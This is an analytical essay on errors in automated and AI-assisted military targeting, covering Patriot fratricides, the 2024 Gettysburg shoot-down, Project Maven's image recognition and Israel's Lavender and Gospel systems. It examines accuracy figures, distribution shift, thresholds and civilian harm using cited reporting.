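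Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry describes the crew that fired on the Tornado as "fully trained", but only for generic threats, not for the specific threats from Iraq or for spotting false alarms. Hawley adds that the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience after 1991. He thinks an automated system becomes fully automatic in practice when its crew is poorly trained, because the crew cannot tell when to intervene.

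The inquiry did not rank these causes, and its findings suggest that fixing any of several might have saved the Tornado. A working IFF reply would have prevented the engagement, and a delay in firing probably would have too. Planners could also have routed returning aircraft around the Patriot batteries, but they had not considered the batteries' likely arcs of fire when they drew up the published route that the Tornado followed. Poor integration explains much of this, but the broken transponder was an ordinary equipment failure.

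Many training exercises had already revealed poor IFF performance, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. Hawley says that operational tests before 2003 had produced some of the same kinds of incident and that the Army did not act on them. One reason may be the way the Pentagon buys weapons. Hawley explains that most serious testing happens when development is nearly complete and there is rarely time or money left to redesign anything. *Machine Failing* (2024) also argues that flaws in acquisition and software development contributed to the Patriot shoot-downs, the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the USS McCain's fatal collision in 2017.

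### Why a low error rate was not low enough

The Board described the war as "a 4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio". A ratio like that greatly reduces precision, the share of alarms that are real.

Suppose a system detects every hostile missile and wrongly marks 0.1 per cent of friendly aircraft as hostile. If it meets 4,000 friendly aircraft for each hostile missile, it raises four false alarms for each true one. In a test with equal numbers of each, false alarms are very rare:

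| | Test with equal numbers | War at 4,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile missiles | 1,000 | 10 |
| Friendly aircraft | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| True alarms | 1,000 | 10 |
| False alarms | 1 | 40 |
| Precision | 99.9% | 20% |

With perfect detection, the general formula is:

precision = 1 / (1 + R × f)

Here R is the number of friendly aircraft per hostile missile and f is the false-positive rate. When R is 4,000, the system can reach 99 per cent precision only if it marks no more than about one friendly aircraft in 400,000 as hostile. Testers would need to see about 1.2 million independent friendly tracks without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the system met this limit.

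The Board's ratio is rough. Dividing 41,000 sorties by nine engagements gives about 4,600 to 1. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Iraq also launched six missiles that Patriot crews did not fire at because of where they would land. Counting those lowers the ratio to about 2,700 to 1, which would give the imagined system a precision of 27 per cent. The ratio is also rough because some sorties never came near a Patriot and others passed several batteries. The Board estimated that 60 fire units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected eventually.

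Patriot's actual record was much better than the example. US units fired on 11 tracks. According to Hawley's 2011 article, nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, which gives a precision of 82 per cent. With 41,000 sorties flown, that is about one mistaken engagement per 20,000 sorties. These figures leave out the false tracks that crews saw but did not fire at. If Hawley is right that interference created the track in the F/A-18 case, that error did not start with a misclassified aircraft, so the calculation fits the Tornado case better.

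### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to request approval, so this largely took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

The Army later added a control, Weapon Safe, that requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement. It also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it did not lengthen the training much. Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in later operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. The British inquiry's reviewer recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit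 warning for every kind of IFF failure.

The Board wanted operators to have more control, which seems right for a war like the one in 2003. But Hawley still thinks a highly automated mode is necessary against a large missile salvo, which could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot. Human approval is also a limited safeguard. CNA (2018), a research organisation that studies military operations for the US Navy, found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, including cases in which soldiers mistook civilians for fighters.

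### The Gettysburg shoot-down of 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived. The ship's crew, under attack from Houthi forces in Yemen, had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation at length.

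Much of this resembles the 2003 Patriot case. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The data link that shared aircraft positions had dropped out repeatedly, and the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. But here the captain himself decided to fire. The investigators held him responsible, though they also found that action at several levels could have prevented the shoot-down. Requiring his approval did not help much, because he had lost track of the situation and his team could not help him work out what was happening.

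U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blamed a lack of joint training, of cohesion across the group and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. It did not mention the faulty equipment. Yet a senior officer told reporters that the software problem affecting IFF had existed "across the board", on other ships as well as the Gettysburg. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on fixing faults in the Aegis system.

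## Project Maven's image recognition, 2017 to 2024

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video, has no written list of classification criteria that investigators could check after an accident. Engineers wrote such criteria for Patriot, and British investigators who read them after the Tornado was lost concluded that they were too broad. It is also hard for outsiders to find out whether one of Maven's models played a part in a strike.

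People use the name Maven for two things. Maven image recognition is a set of models that detect objects in drone and satellite imagery. The Maven Smart System is a platform from the data company Palantir that combines those detections with data from many other sources for planning and targeting. US forces have used the platform in the 2026 war with Iran.

Much of the public history comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from the book, describes a team that pushed minimally tested software into live wars. In his review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) notes that the programme's budget is classified and that reporters cannot obtain its records through freedom of information requests. He finds Manson even-handed but raises the possibility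 that her sources sometimes gave her a curated view.

### Training the models and trying them in Somalia

The US military was recording far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Colonel Drew Cukor of the Marine Corps proposed using AI to search it, and a colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a demonstration model on unclassified footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared. According to Kraus, this was enough to impress Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017.

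Developers usually train this kind of detector on images in which people have drawn a box around each object and typed its name. The model produces its own boxes and names, and training software measures how far these are from the human ones and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. This is repeated over many thousands of examples. The finished model can mark objects in footage that nobody has labelled, but it contains no written definition of a truck that a reviewer could check.

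*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, reports that developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. In December 2017 the team installed them at Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by US special forces. In an interview published as *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people and partly because someone on the team knew a commander.

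The first Maven models performed badly, and operators soon disconnected them. The models processed each frame of video separately, so the box around an object flickered as they found it in one frame and missed it in the next. If a model finds a truck in 80 per cent of frames and the video runs at 30 frames a second, the box disappears from six frames every second. At the same frame rate, one false mark per thousand frames adds up to 108 an hour. The models also marked everything they could, whether or not the analysts cared about it.

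The project then sent a contractor who understood the analysts' work, and he persuaded them to try again. They worked through questions such as whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, since a blob might cover a weapon on the person's shoulder. Later, during a live raid, a model marked someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed, which won over some sceptics. Yet Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections at this stage were wrong.

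Cukor knew the software was unreliable. He argued that it would improve only if soldiers used it in real operations, and that they would learn to trust it only by using it. He had a point about the data, because developers in an American office cannot easily recreate a Somali road at dusk. But this approach means testing the software in a war zone, where residents bear some of the risk of its errors.

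### From sorting video to finding targets

Manson told The Wire China that Maven's founding memo defined it narrowly, as a project to apply AI to drone video. Officials said publicly at the time that the project had nothing to do with targeting. Manson concludes from her interviews that Cukor and his backers intended to use it for targeting from the start.

Manson's account complicates the idea of "intention creep", which Assaad and Dorsey illustrated with Maven. If Manson is right, the analysts' use of the tool changed over the years but the leadership's plan did not, so a legal review based on the expected use should have covered targeting from the beginning.

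By the end of 2018, Maven had reached more than 60 sites, including at least eight in Afghanistan, and its developers had added models for text, photographs and security cameras. Early users saw the detections on whatever screen they already used for drone video. Cukor wanted a single map on which a user could click a white dot, take its coordinates and attack it. He had hoped Google would build this, but Google decided not to renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System.

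In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for targeting, and Maven's developers began training models on satellite images. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used Maven to find Russian forces and passed their locations to the Ukrainians as "points of interest", a name that avoided the word "target". Kraus reports that the corps shared 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

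By then a detection was an early step towards an attack. One officer described accepting the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson also told Hendrix that, in her reporting from 2023 and 2024, the developers described a decision process that had involved people at six points. With the Maven Smart System, computers were replacing people at three of those points, and at another a person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

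### How accurate the models were

The published accuracy figures come from different years, models and conditions, and none describes Maven as it is today. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so closer to 60 per cent of the time and did far worse in snow. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) adds a figure for deserts. The news site Bot Mutiny's summary of Shabibi's work, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), repeats figures from Manson's book for the first models. Defense One reported in 2021 on a separate, experimental model that the US Air Force had tried.

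| Model | Conditions | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Maven models | New terrain, uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny |
| Early Maven models | Use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Maven, reported in 2024 | Identifying tanks | Close to 60%, against 84% for people | Bloomberg |
| Maven, reported in 2026 | Desert where weather changes the landscape | Can drop below 30% | Airwars |
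| Experimental Air Force model | New sensor and camera angle | About 25%, against a believed 90% | Defense One |

These percentages do not all measure the same thing. The Somalia figure relates to precision, because it counts wrong marks as a share of all marks. The Bloomberg figure seems closer to recall, the share of real tanks that the model finds. If so, Maven missed about 40 of every 100 tanks, which is a problem for the army facing them. The figure does not measure how often the model marked tractors as tanks, which is the error that matters most to civilians such as farmers.

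Analysts also make mistakes, and in this case they were wrong about one time in six. An army might reasonably accept a less accurate model that searches a hundred times more imagery, as long as people check each mark before anyone acts on it.

No later official accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public. Officials have talked more openly about its speed and growth. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of the project, said in 2025 that the number of users had more than quadrupled since early 2024. According to Airwars, he also said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, choosing or dismissing targets.

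### Distribution shift in practice

Distribution shift explains much of the variation in these figures. An image recognition model relies on whatever patterns best separated the labelled objects from their surroundings in its training images. Some of these patterns belong to the object, such as the shape of a turret, and others to the setting, such as the contrast between a dark vehicle and pale ground, or the vehicle's midday shadow. Both kinds work equally well as long as the setting stays the same, so developers cannot tell from good scores in a familiar setting which kind the model depends on.

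Terrain and weather change how vehicles and their surroundings look. Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the models US forces brought to the war in Ukraine had not been adapted to that country, to snow or to tanks. Snow lightens the ground, hides tracks and covers part of the vehicle. In deserts, sudden changes in weather can alter the landscape between flights.

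An average score can hide this, as with the pipe trucks in the launcher trial. A model that scores 65 per cent on clear images and 25 per cent on snowy ones scores 60 per cent overall if one test image in eight shows snow, but 45 per cent if half do.

In an Air Force trial, developers had trained the model on images from one sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. The Air Force then gave it images from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. From above, a missile on its launcher has a different outline and shadow. The model was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence scores were about 90 per cent. The general who described the trial called it "confidently wrong". An officer who relied on those scores would have expected about one answer in ten to be wrong, when in fact about three in four were. Raising the required score would not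 have helped much, because the wrong answers also had high scores.

Enemies can deliberately change how targets appear in images. Airwars lists dense foliage and decoys among the things that hinder Maven. Camouflage mostly causes missed targets, while decoys cause false identifications. Striking a decoy may only waste a missile, but it could harm civilians if the decoy is near a house. Developers cannot collect the relevant examples in advance because an enemy can observe which vehicles survive and copy the way they were hidden.

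Developers later collected many images of Chinese ships and trained Maven models on them for use on drone boats. Manson told Hendrix that spray on the lens could sometimes make the model lose track of a vessel. Some officials were willing to accept more errors at sea, because a missile that misses there usually hits water.

The usual remedy is retraining. In Ukraine the corps gathered new satellite images and asked companies such as Microsoft and Amazon for better models overnight. The companies trained them on images of the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv, and the results improved. But retraining requires someone to notice the problem and label examples of the new conditions, and a model delivered the next morning has had very little testing. The column was also an unusually easy case because it contained few tractors that a model could mistake for military vehicles.

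### The strike at Barisha, 2019

A detection can be correct and still lead to civilian deaths. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Three men were driving home from work at an olive press about 300 metres away. Most American surveillance focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

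The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026.

The model correctly marked a vehicle that people had overlooked, which would count as an impressive success in a laboratory test. If the men were labourers, as Barakat says, the mistake was to treat them as a threat. No public information shows what the commander saw on the screen, how long he had to decide, or whether anyone tried to find out who was in the car.

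The software may still have been one of the causes, because without the detection the men might have driven home unnoticed. A more accurate version of Maven would have marked their car too. The ability to detect what people miss had persuaded the sceptics in Somalia, but it also brings more people and vehicles to a commander's attention in the middle of a raid. Someone must then judge who they are, which an object detector does not do.

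A drone strike in Kabul during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan killed ten civilians without any involvement of Maven. Some of Maven's supporters see the strike as a reason to use AI, and a member of the Maven team later argued that the ten would be alive if the Pentagon had applied it to drone video sooner. A detector might reveal a child whom a tired analyst has missed, allowing the crew to hold its fire. But a crew that has mistaken a civilian for a fighter needs information about the person's identity, which a box labelled "person" would not provide.

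### The strikes near al-Qaim, 2024

On the night of 2 to 3 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for a drone attack that killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car near al-Qaim in western Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away.

That month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped to identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. Airwars believes this was the first time the US military had publicly linked AI to particular strikes.

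The military later accepted that it had killed civilians that night, though published accounts differ on the number. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, a repost of an article in The Independent, cites an official report of late 2024 that found two civilian deaths "more likely than not". Airwars cites a review released in summer 2025 in which the military admitted one civilian casualty. Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence dated January 2025 but say they received no compensation.

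Airwars and The Independent asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described.

Airwars calls the two statements apparently contradictory. Both could be true if nobody recorded which strikes began with a Maven detection. An investigator would then find no indication of AI whether or not analysts had used it, so the first statement would be weak evidence that they hadn't used it. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to select the target.

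So this strike cannot count as a proven failure of Maven. The model may have played no part in it, in which case the whole error was the targeting staff's. It may have marked the right car, and al-Rawi died because he was too close. That would raise the question of whether anyone looked for bystanders, which is a matter of precautions and of the estimate of civilian harm. Or the model may have marked the wrong car, the only case in which better image recognition would have been an obvious remedy.

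The missing record is itself a fault in how the military integrated the tool. Supporters of the Maven Smart System told Manson that it could improve accountability because it tags every piece of data. Whitworth's agency has since created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. Such labels would help investigators if they stayed attached to the target through the strike and the later inquiry. Central Command's answer in 2026 suggests that they did not stay attached in 2024.

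### Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia

Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, Shabibi compared Somalia before and after Maven arrived. In the version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), he writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny's summary of that article gives the counts for the two years before and after December 2017. The comparisons in the last column, and the deaths per strike, follow from them:

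| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Civilian deaths rose by a factor of about 3.2 because the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4 and deaths per strike by a factor of 1.3. If deaths per strike had not changed, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By this calculation, roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes and 19 from the increase in deaths per strike.

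The higher toll per strike could be due to chance. "About 1 in 7" of 64 strikes is nine, and "more than 1 in 5" of 153 is at least 31. If the true share had stayed the same and the strikes were independent, a gap this large would appear about a quarter of the time. The rise in the number of strikes is too large to be due to chance.

In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and loosened the requirements for strikes there. The earlier policy had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Trump's administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could account for both parts of the increase, since commanders could attack more often and accept more risk to civilians each time.

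The timing gives this explanation some support. The War Horse, a news site that covers the US military, cites Airwars data showing 19 strikes in 2016. If Airwars counted them the same way as the 64 strikes in the two years before Maven, the other 45 or so took place in the rest of that period, nearly all of which was in 2017. Strikes would then have more than doubled before the first model was installed. The operators at Baledogle also disconnected the models at first and took time to make any use of them.

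IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) reports that US forces carried out 124 strikes in Somalia in 2025, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the need for White House approval of strikes outside declared war zones. The previous record was 63, in 2019. A spokeswoman for US Africa Command linked the increase to Hegseth's directive. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) cites figures from the think tank New America showing more strikes in 2025 than during the Bush, Obama and Biden presidencies combined. The US military was expanding its use of Maven while Biden was president, yet it carried out fewer strikes in Somalia in his four years than in 2025 alone.

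Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a wider investigation, covering 884 air operations, that also used Airwars data. The investigation too linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept.

Maven could still have contributed. The project aimed to find more targets faster, and a commander with permission to strike more often needs more targets, so looser rules and faster detection could each have made the other more effective. The comparison also doesn't show that Maven failed to protect anyone, because nobody knows how many civilians the additional strikes would have killed without it. But the evidence from Somalia doesn't support Palantir's claim that its technology is "critical" to protecting civilians.

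Civilian casualty counts are uncertain. By early 2020, Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020), while Airwars thought the number of deaths might be as much as 6,800 per cent higher. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that Amnesty International found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes.

Airwars' totals depend on which strikes it includes. Its archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The study's minimum for only four of those years is 104, presumably because it also includes strikes that Airwars attributed less firmly to US forces. Another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, supplied much of the information from before 2019, so the collection method may have changed partway through the "after" period. More thorough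 reporting in the later years would have made the toll per strike appear to rise even if it had stayed the same.

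## Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Comparing Somalia before and after Maven could not separate the effects of faster software and looser rules on strikes. More is known about Gaza, because Israeli intelligence officers have described both the software and the rules. But they spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

Israel began its bombing campaign after Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and abducted 240. By mid-December Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, or over 300 a day, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Newcastle University (2026) cites an estimate of more than 75,000 people killed in Gaza since the war began.

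### What the three systems did

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other objects to attack. Israel's military, the IDF (2024), confirms that it first used the program in a 2021 operation. It says Gospel combines data from many sources and points analysts to objects that may be linked to an armed group. The Conversation recounts an investigation in which a former intelligence officer called the system "a mass assassination factory". No accuracy figure for Gospel appears to be public.

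Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published jointly with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers had trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it searched the population for people with similar characteristics. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target.

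"Where's Daddy?" tracked the marked people and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's home. The IDF does not discuss this program in its account.

In earlier wars, the officers said, Israel bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after staff had spent a long time on each case. After 7 October the army decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it needed software to find them. An officer confirmed that a marked person was male, and someone entered him into the tracking program. The army allowed a fixed number of civilian deaths for each junior target. Another program estimated how many civilians were in each home, but according to the investigation its estimates were inaccurate. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night and usually with an unguided bomb that destroyed the whole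 building. Nobody verified the man's location in real time, so the air force sometimes bombed the house when he was not there.

### Testimony, denials and outside evidence

Fortune (2024) points out that +972 Magazine shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, warns that the reports are hard to verify and that outsiders do not know exactly what data Lavender uses.

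Some supporting evidence predates the war. In a lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, the head of the AI centre of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a program that rated people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. The program had helped find Hamas missile commanders in 2021, so the army already had a scoring system of this kind, whether or not it was an early version of Lavender.

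UN figures cited by +972 Magazine also fit the officers' description of attacks on homes. Of the people killed in the first month of the war, 6,120, more than half, belonged to 1,340 families. The figures cannot show which software, if any, the army used to choose those homes.

Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* reports that the military left personal information, including the surnames of large extended families, in the source code of its evacuation website. This is good evidence of careless data handling, but weak evidence about the accuracy of Lavender's scores. The military did not answer the questions Human Rights Watch sent in May 2024.

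The IDF calls it "completely false" that its tools autonomously select targets or that it uses them to break the law. But the officers did not claim that Lavender attacked people without human approval. They said that people approved its choices with hardly any checking, and on this the two sides contradict each other directly:

| Claim | Who made it to +972 Magazine | What the IDF says |
|---|---|---|
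| Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza | Several officers | Lavender is a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| It marked up to 37,000 people | Four officers | No such kill list exists |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on a junior target | One senior officer, identified as B. | An analyst must independently examine every target |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior target | Two officers | Staff must weigh the expected harm of each strike individually |

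IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean policy institute, describes both programs as aids that combine intelligence to create target profiles. This description fits either side's account, because the two sides differ mainly on how carefully people checked the profiles.

### The 90 per cent check

The officers said Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

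The staff sampled people whom Lavender had already marked, so the 90 per cent is an estimate of precision. If that rate also held for the 37,000 people marked at the peak, about 3,700 of them were marked by mistake. As with Patriot, a very low false-positive rate can produce that many errors. If 40,000 of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents were militants, Lavender wrongly marked only about 0.16 per cent of everyone else.

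The sample was probably large enough. If the staff checked 300 people, the margin of error is a little over three percentage points, which puts the number of people wrongly marked between about 2,400 and 5,000.

A bigger uncertainty is what the staff counted as correct. +972 Magazine writes in one passage that they checked for affiliation with Hamas, and in another that the remaining 10 per cent were not members of Hamas's military wing. These standards differ because Hamas governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil servants who were not fighters. If the staff checked only for affiliation, and 10 of every 90 people they counted as correct were civilian employees, only 80 of every 100 marked people would have been fighters. A list of 37,000 would then have contained about 7,400 people who were not fighters.

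It is also unclear how the staff determined whether Lavender was right. If they relied on the same phone records as Lavender, a phone that had changed hands could have misled them too. The records became less reliable during the war as people fled their homes, lost phones and lent them to relatives. This is a form of distribution shift, so a sample taken in October could not show how accurate the program would be in December.

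Even a perfect result would not have shown who was in the house when the bomb fell. The staff checked whether a person belonged on the list, but not whether "Where's Daddy?" had located him correctly or how many relatives lived with him. One officer gave the example of a Hamas member at home with ten civilians. Bombing that house would kill the civilians even if Lavender had identified the man correctly.

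### How a threshold changes the number of targets

B. said that superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that on days when too few people scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold adds people to the list without changing the model.

Suppose a program scores two million people, of whom 30,000 are fighters. These figures are invented, but they show what typically happens as the required score falls:

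| Required score | People marked | Fighters marked | Wrongly marked | Precision | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% | 20,500 |
| 80 | 20,000 | 17,500 | 2,500 | 88% | 12,500 |
| 70 | 40,000 | 25,500 | 14,500 | 64% | 4,500 |

Lowering the required score from 90 to 70 quadruples the number of people marked and multiplies the number of mistakes by 29. If the army had checked a random sample at a score of 80, it would have found a precision of about 88 per cent. Lowering the score from 80 to 70 adds 20,000 people, of whom 12,000 are not fighters, and the sample would have included none of them.

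The estimate of 3,700 people wrongly marked could be too low. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number changed constantly with the threshold and with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. With a broader definition, he said, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. If the staff did their check when the threshold was higher, the people added later were probably less likely to be militants.

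Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, analyses the reported use of Lavender without assuming that the reports are accurate. He gives the example of a strict threshold at which 99 per cent of the people marked are real targets, but half of all real targets go unmarked. He treats the choice of threshold as a precaution that the law of war requires when feasible. A commander may therefore consider how many fighters a strict threshold would miss, but must weigh this against how many civilians it would protect. An officer who lowers the threshold because the day's list of targets has run out has not weighed the two.

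### Learning from phone records

A uniform reliably marks someone as a soldier, but fighters in Gaza generally did not wear one. Software therefore has to infer membership in an armed group from what Wolf calls proxy features, which are characteristics that tend to go with membership but do not make anyone a lawful target. Each feature may be weak evidence by itself, but several together may be much stronger evidence.

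The best-known examples are membership in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, a new phone every few months and frequent changes of address. Wolf lists them as features that Israel reportedly used. But +972 Magazine took them from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 that does not mention Lavender by name, so Lavender may not have used them.

The labels in Lavender's training data may have caused further errors. An officer who had worked with the data scientists who trained Lavender said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, applying it to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, some of them civil defence workers, whom he did not regard as militants.

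Civil defence workers rescue people from bombed buildings, so their phones might show bursts of short calls after an air strike, regular contact with officials and frequent trips to damaged areas. If developers label these workers as operatives, the model learns to associate this pattern with militants and may then give high scores to ambulance drivers who share it. The civil defence workers' own high scores would match the labels, and staff who used the same loose definition in the 90 per cent check would have marked them as correct.

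The officers said Lavender also sometimes marked militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. According to B., most of its mistakes happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. Better labels would have protected civil defence workers, but to protect people who had been given a militant's phone, the army needed up-to-date information about who was using it.

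### How errors pass along the chain

Wolf divides the process into legal qualification, classification and location, and a mistake at any of these stages can lead to an attack on a civilian:

- Legal qualification is the decision about which groups of people or objects the army may lawfully attack. There is no sign that Lavender or any other AI system took part in this. If officials wrongly decide that police officers are lawful targets, even a perfect program will mark the wrong people.
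- Classification assigns a particular person to one of those groups. Lavender did this with its scores, and the 90 per cent figure relates only to this stage.
- Location means finding the classified person, which also requires identifying him. "Where's Daddy?" did at least part of this work.

Soldiers who meet someone in combat usually need to answer only one question, either whether he belongs to the enemy force or whether he is the particular person they are looking for. With Lavender, the army had to decide from data whether a man was a militant and later whether the person entering a house was that man, which gave it more opportunities to make a mistake. Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every stage, since careful classification is of little use if the army then attacks the wrong building. In the Kosovo war, NATO attacked the Chinese embassy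 in Belgrade after mistaking it for a different building.

In 2026 Airwars and the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, published *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual project about such sequences. In a Democracy Now! broadcast interview, also titled *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argued that armies link several kinds of algorithm, each with its own flaws, and the output of one becomes the input of another. Automation bias, she argued, then makes people likely to accept the final recommendation.

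If three steps are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. This is an illustration, because only Lavender's classification has a reported accuracy figure.

The errors may well be correlated. Suppose the army uses the same phone to classify a man as a militant and to locate him, but he has given it to his brother. Lavender scores the brother on the militant's old calls, and "Where's Daddy?" reports that the militant has come home. Both are wrong because the phone has changed hands. All three such steps would be right in 90 per cent of cases if their errors always coincided, and in 70 per cent if they never did. Shared errors make the overall figure better than the 73 per cent expected from independent errors, but they are harder to notice, because an officer who compares the outputs will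 see them agree.

Khlaaf also said in the interview, without naming a source, that such systems have a baseline accuracy of 30 to 60 per cent. That range resembles published results for Maven's image recognition in deserts and its recognition of tanks. It should not be applied to Lavender, which used different data for a different task.

Later steps can also remove errors. Khlaaf cited an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. In one case the software confused "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target list before someone caught the mistake.

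### Checks by analysts and lawyers

The IDF says its procedures include this kind of correction. An analyst must independently examine a suggestion from Gospel and its sources, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. Inclusion in the Lavender database is not enough to make someone a target. After approval, an operational commander considers legal and humanitarian advice and decides whether to attack, and staff must assess proportionality for each strike.

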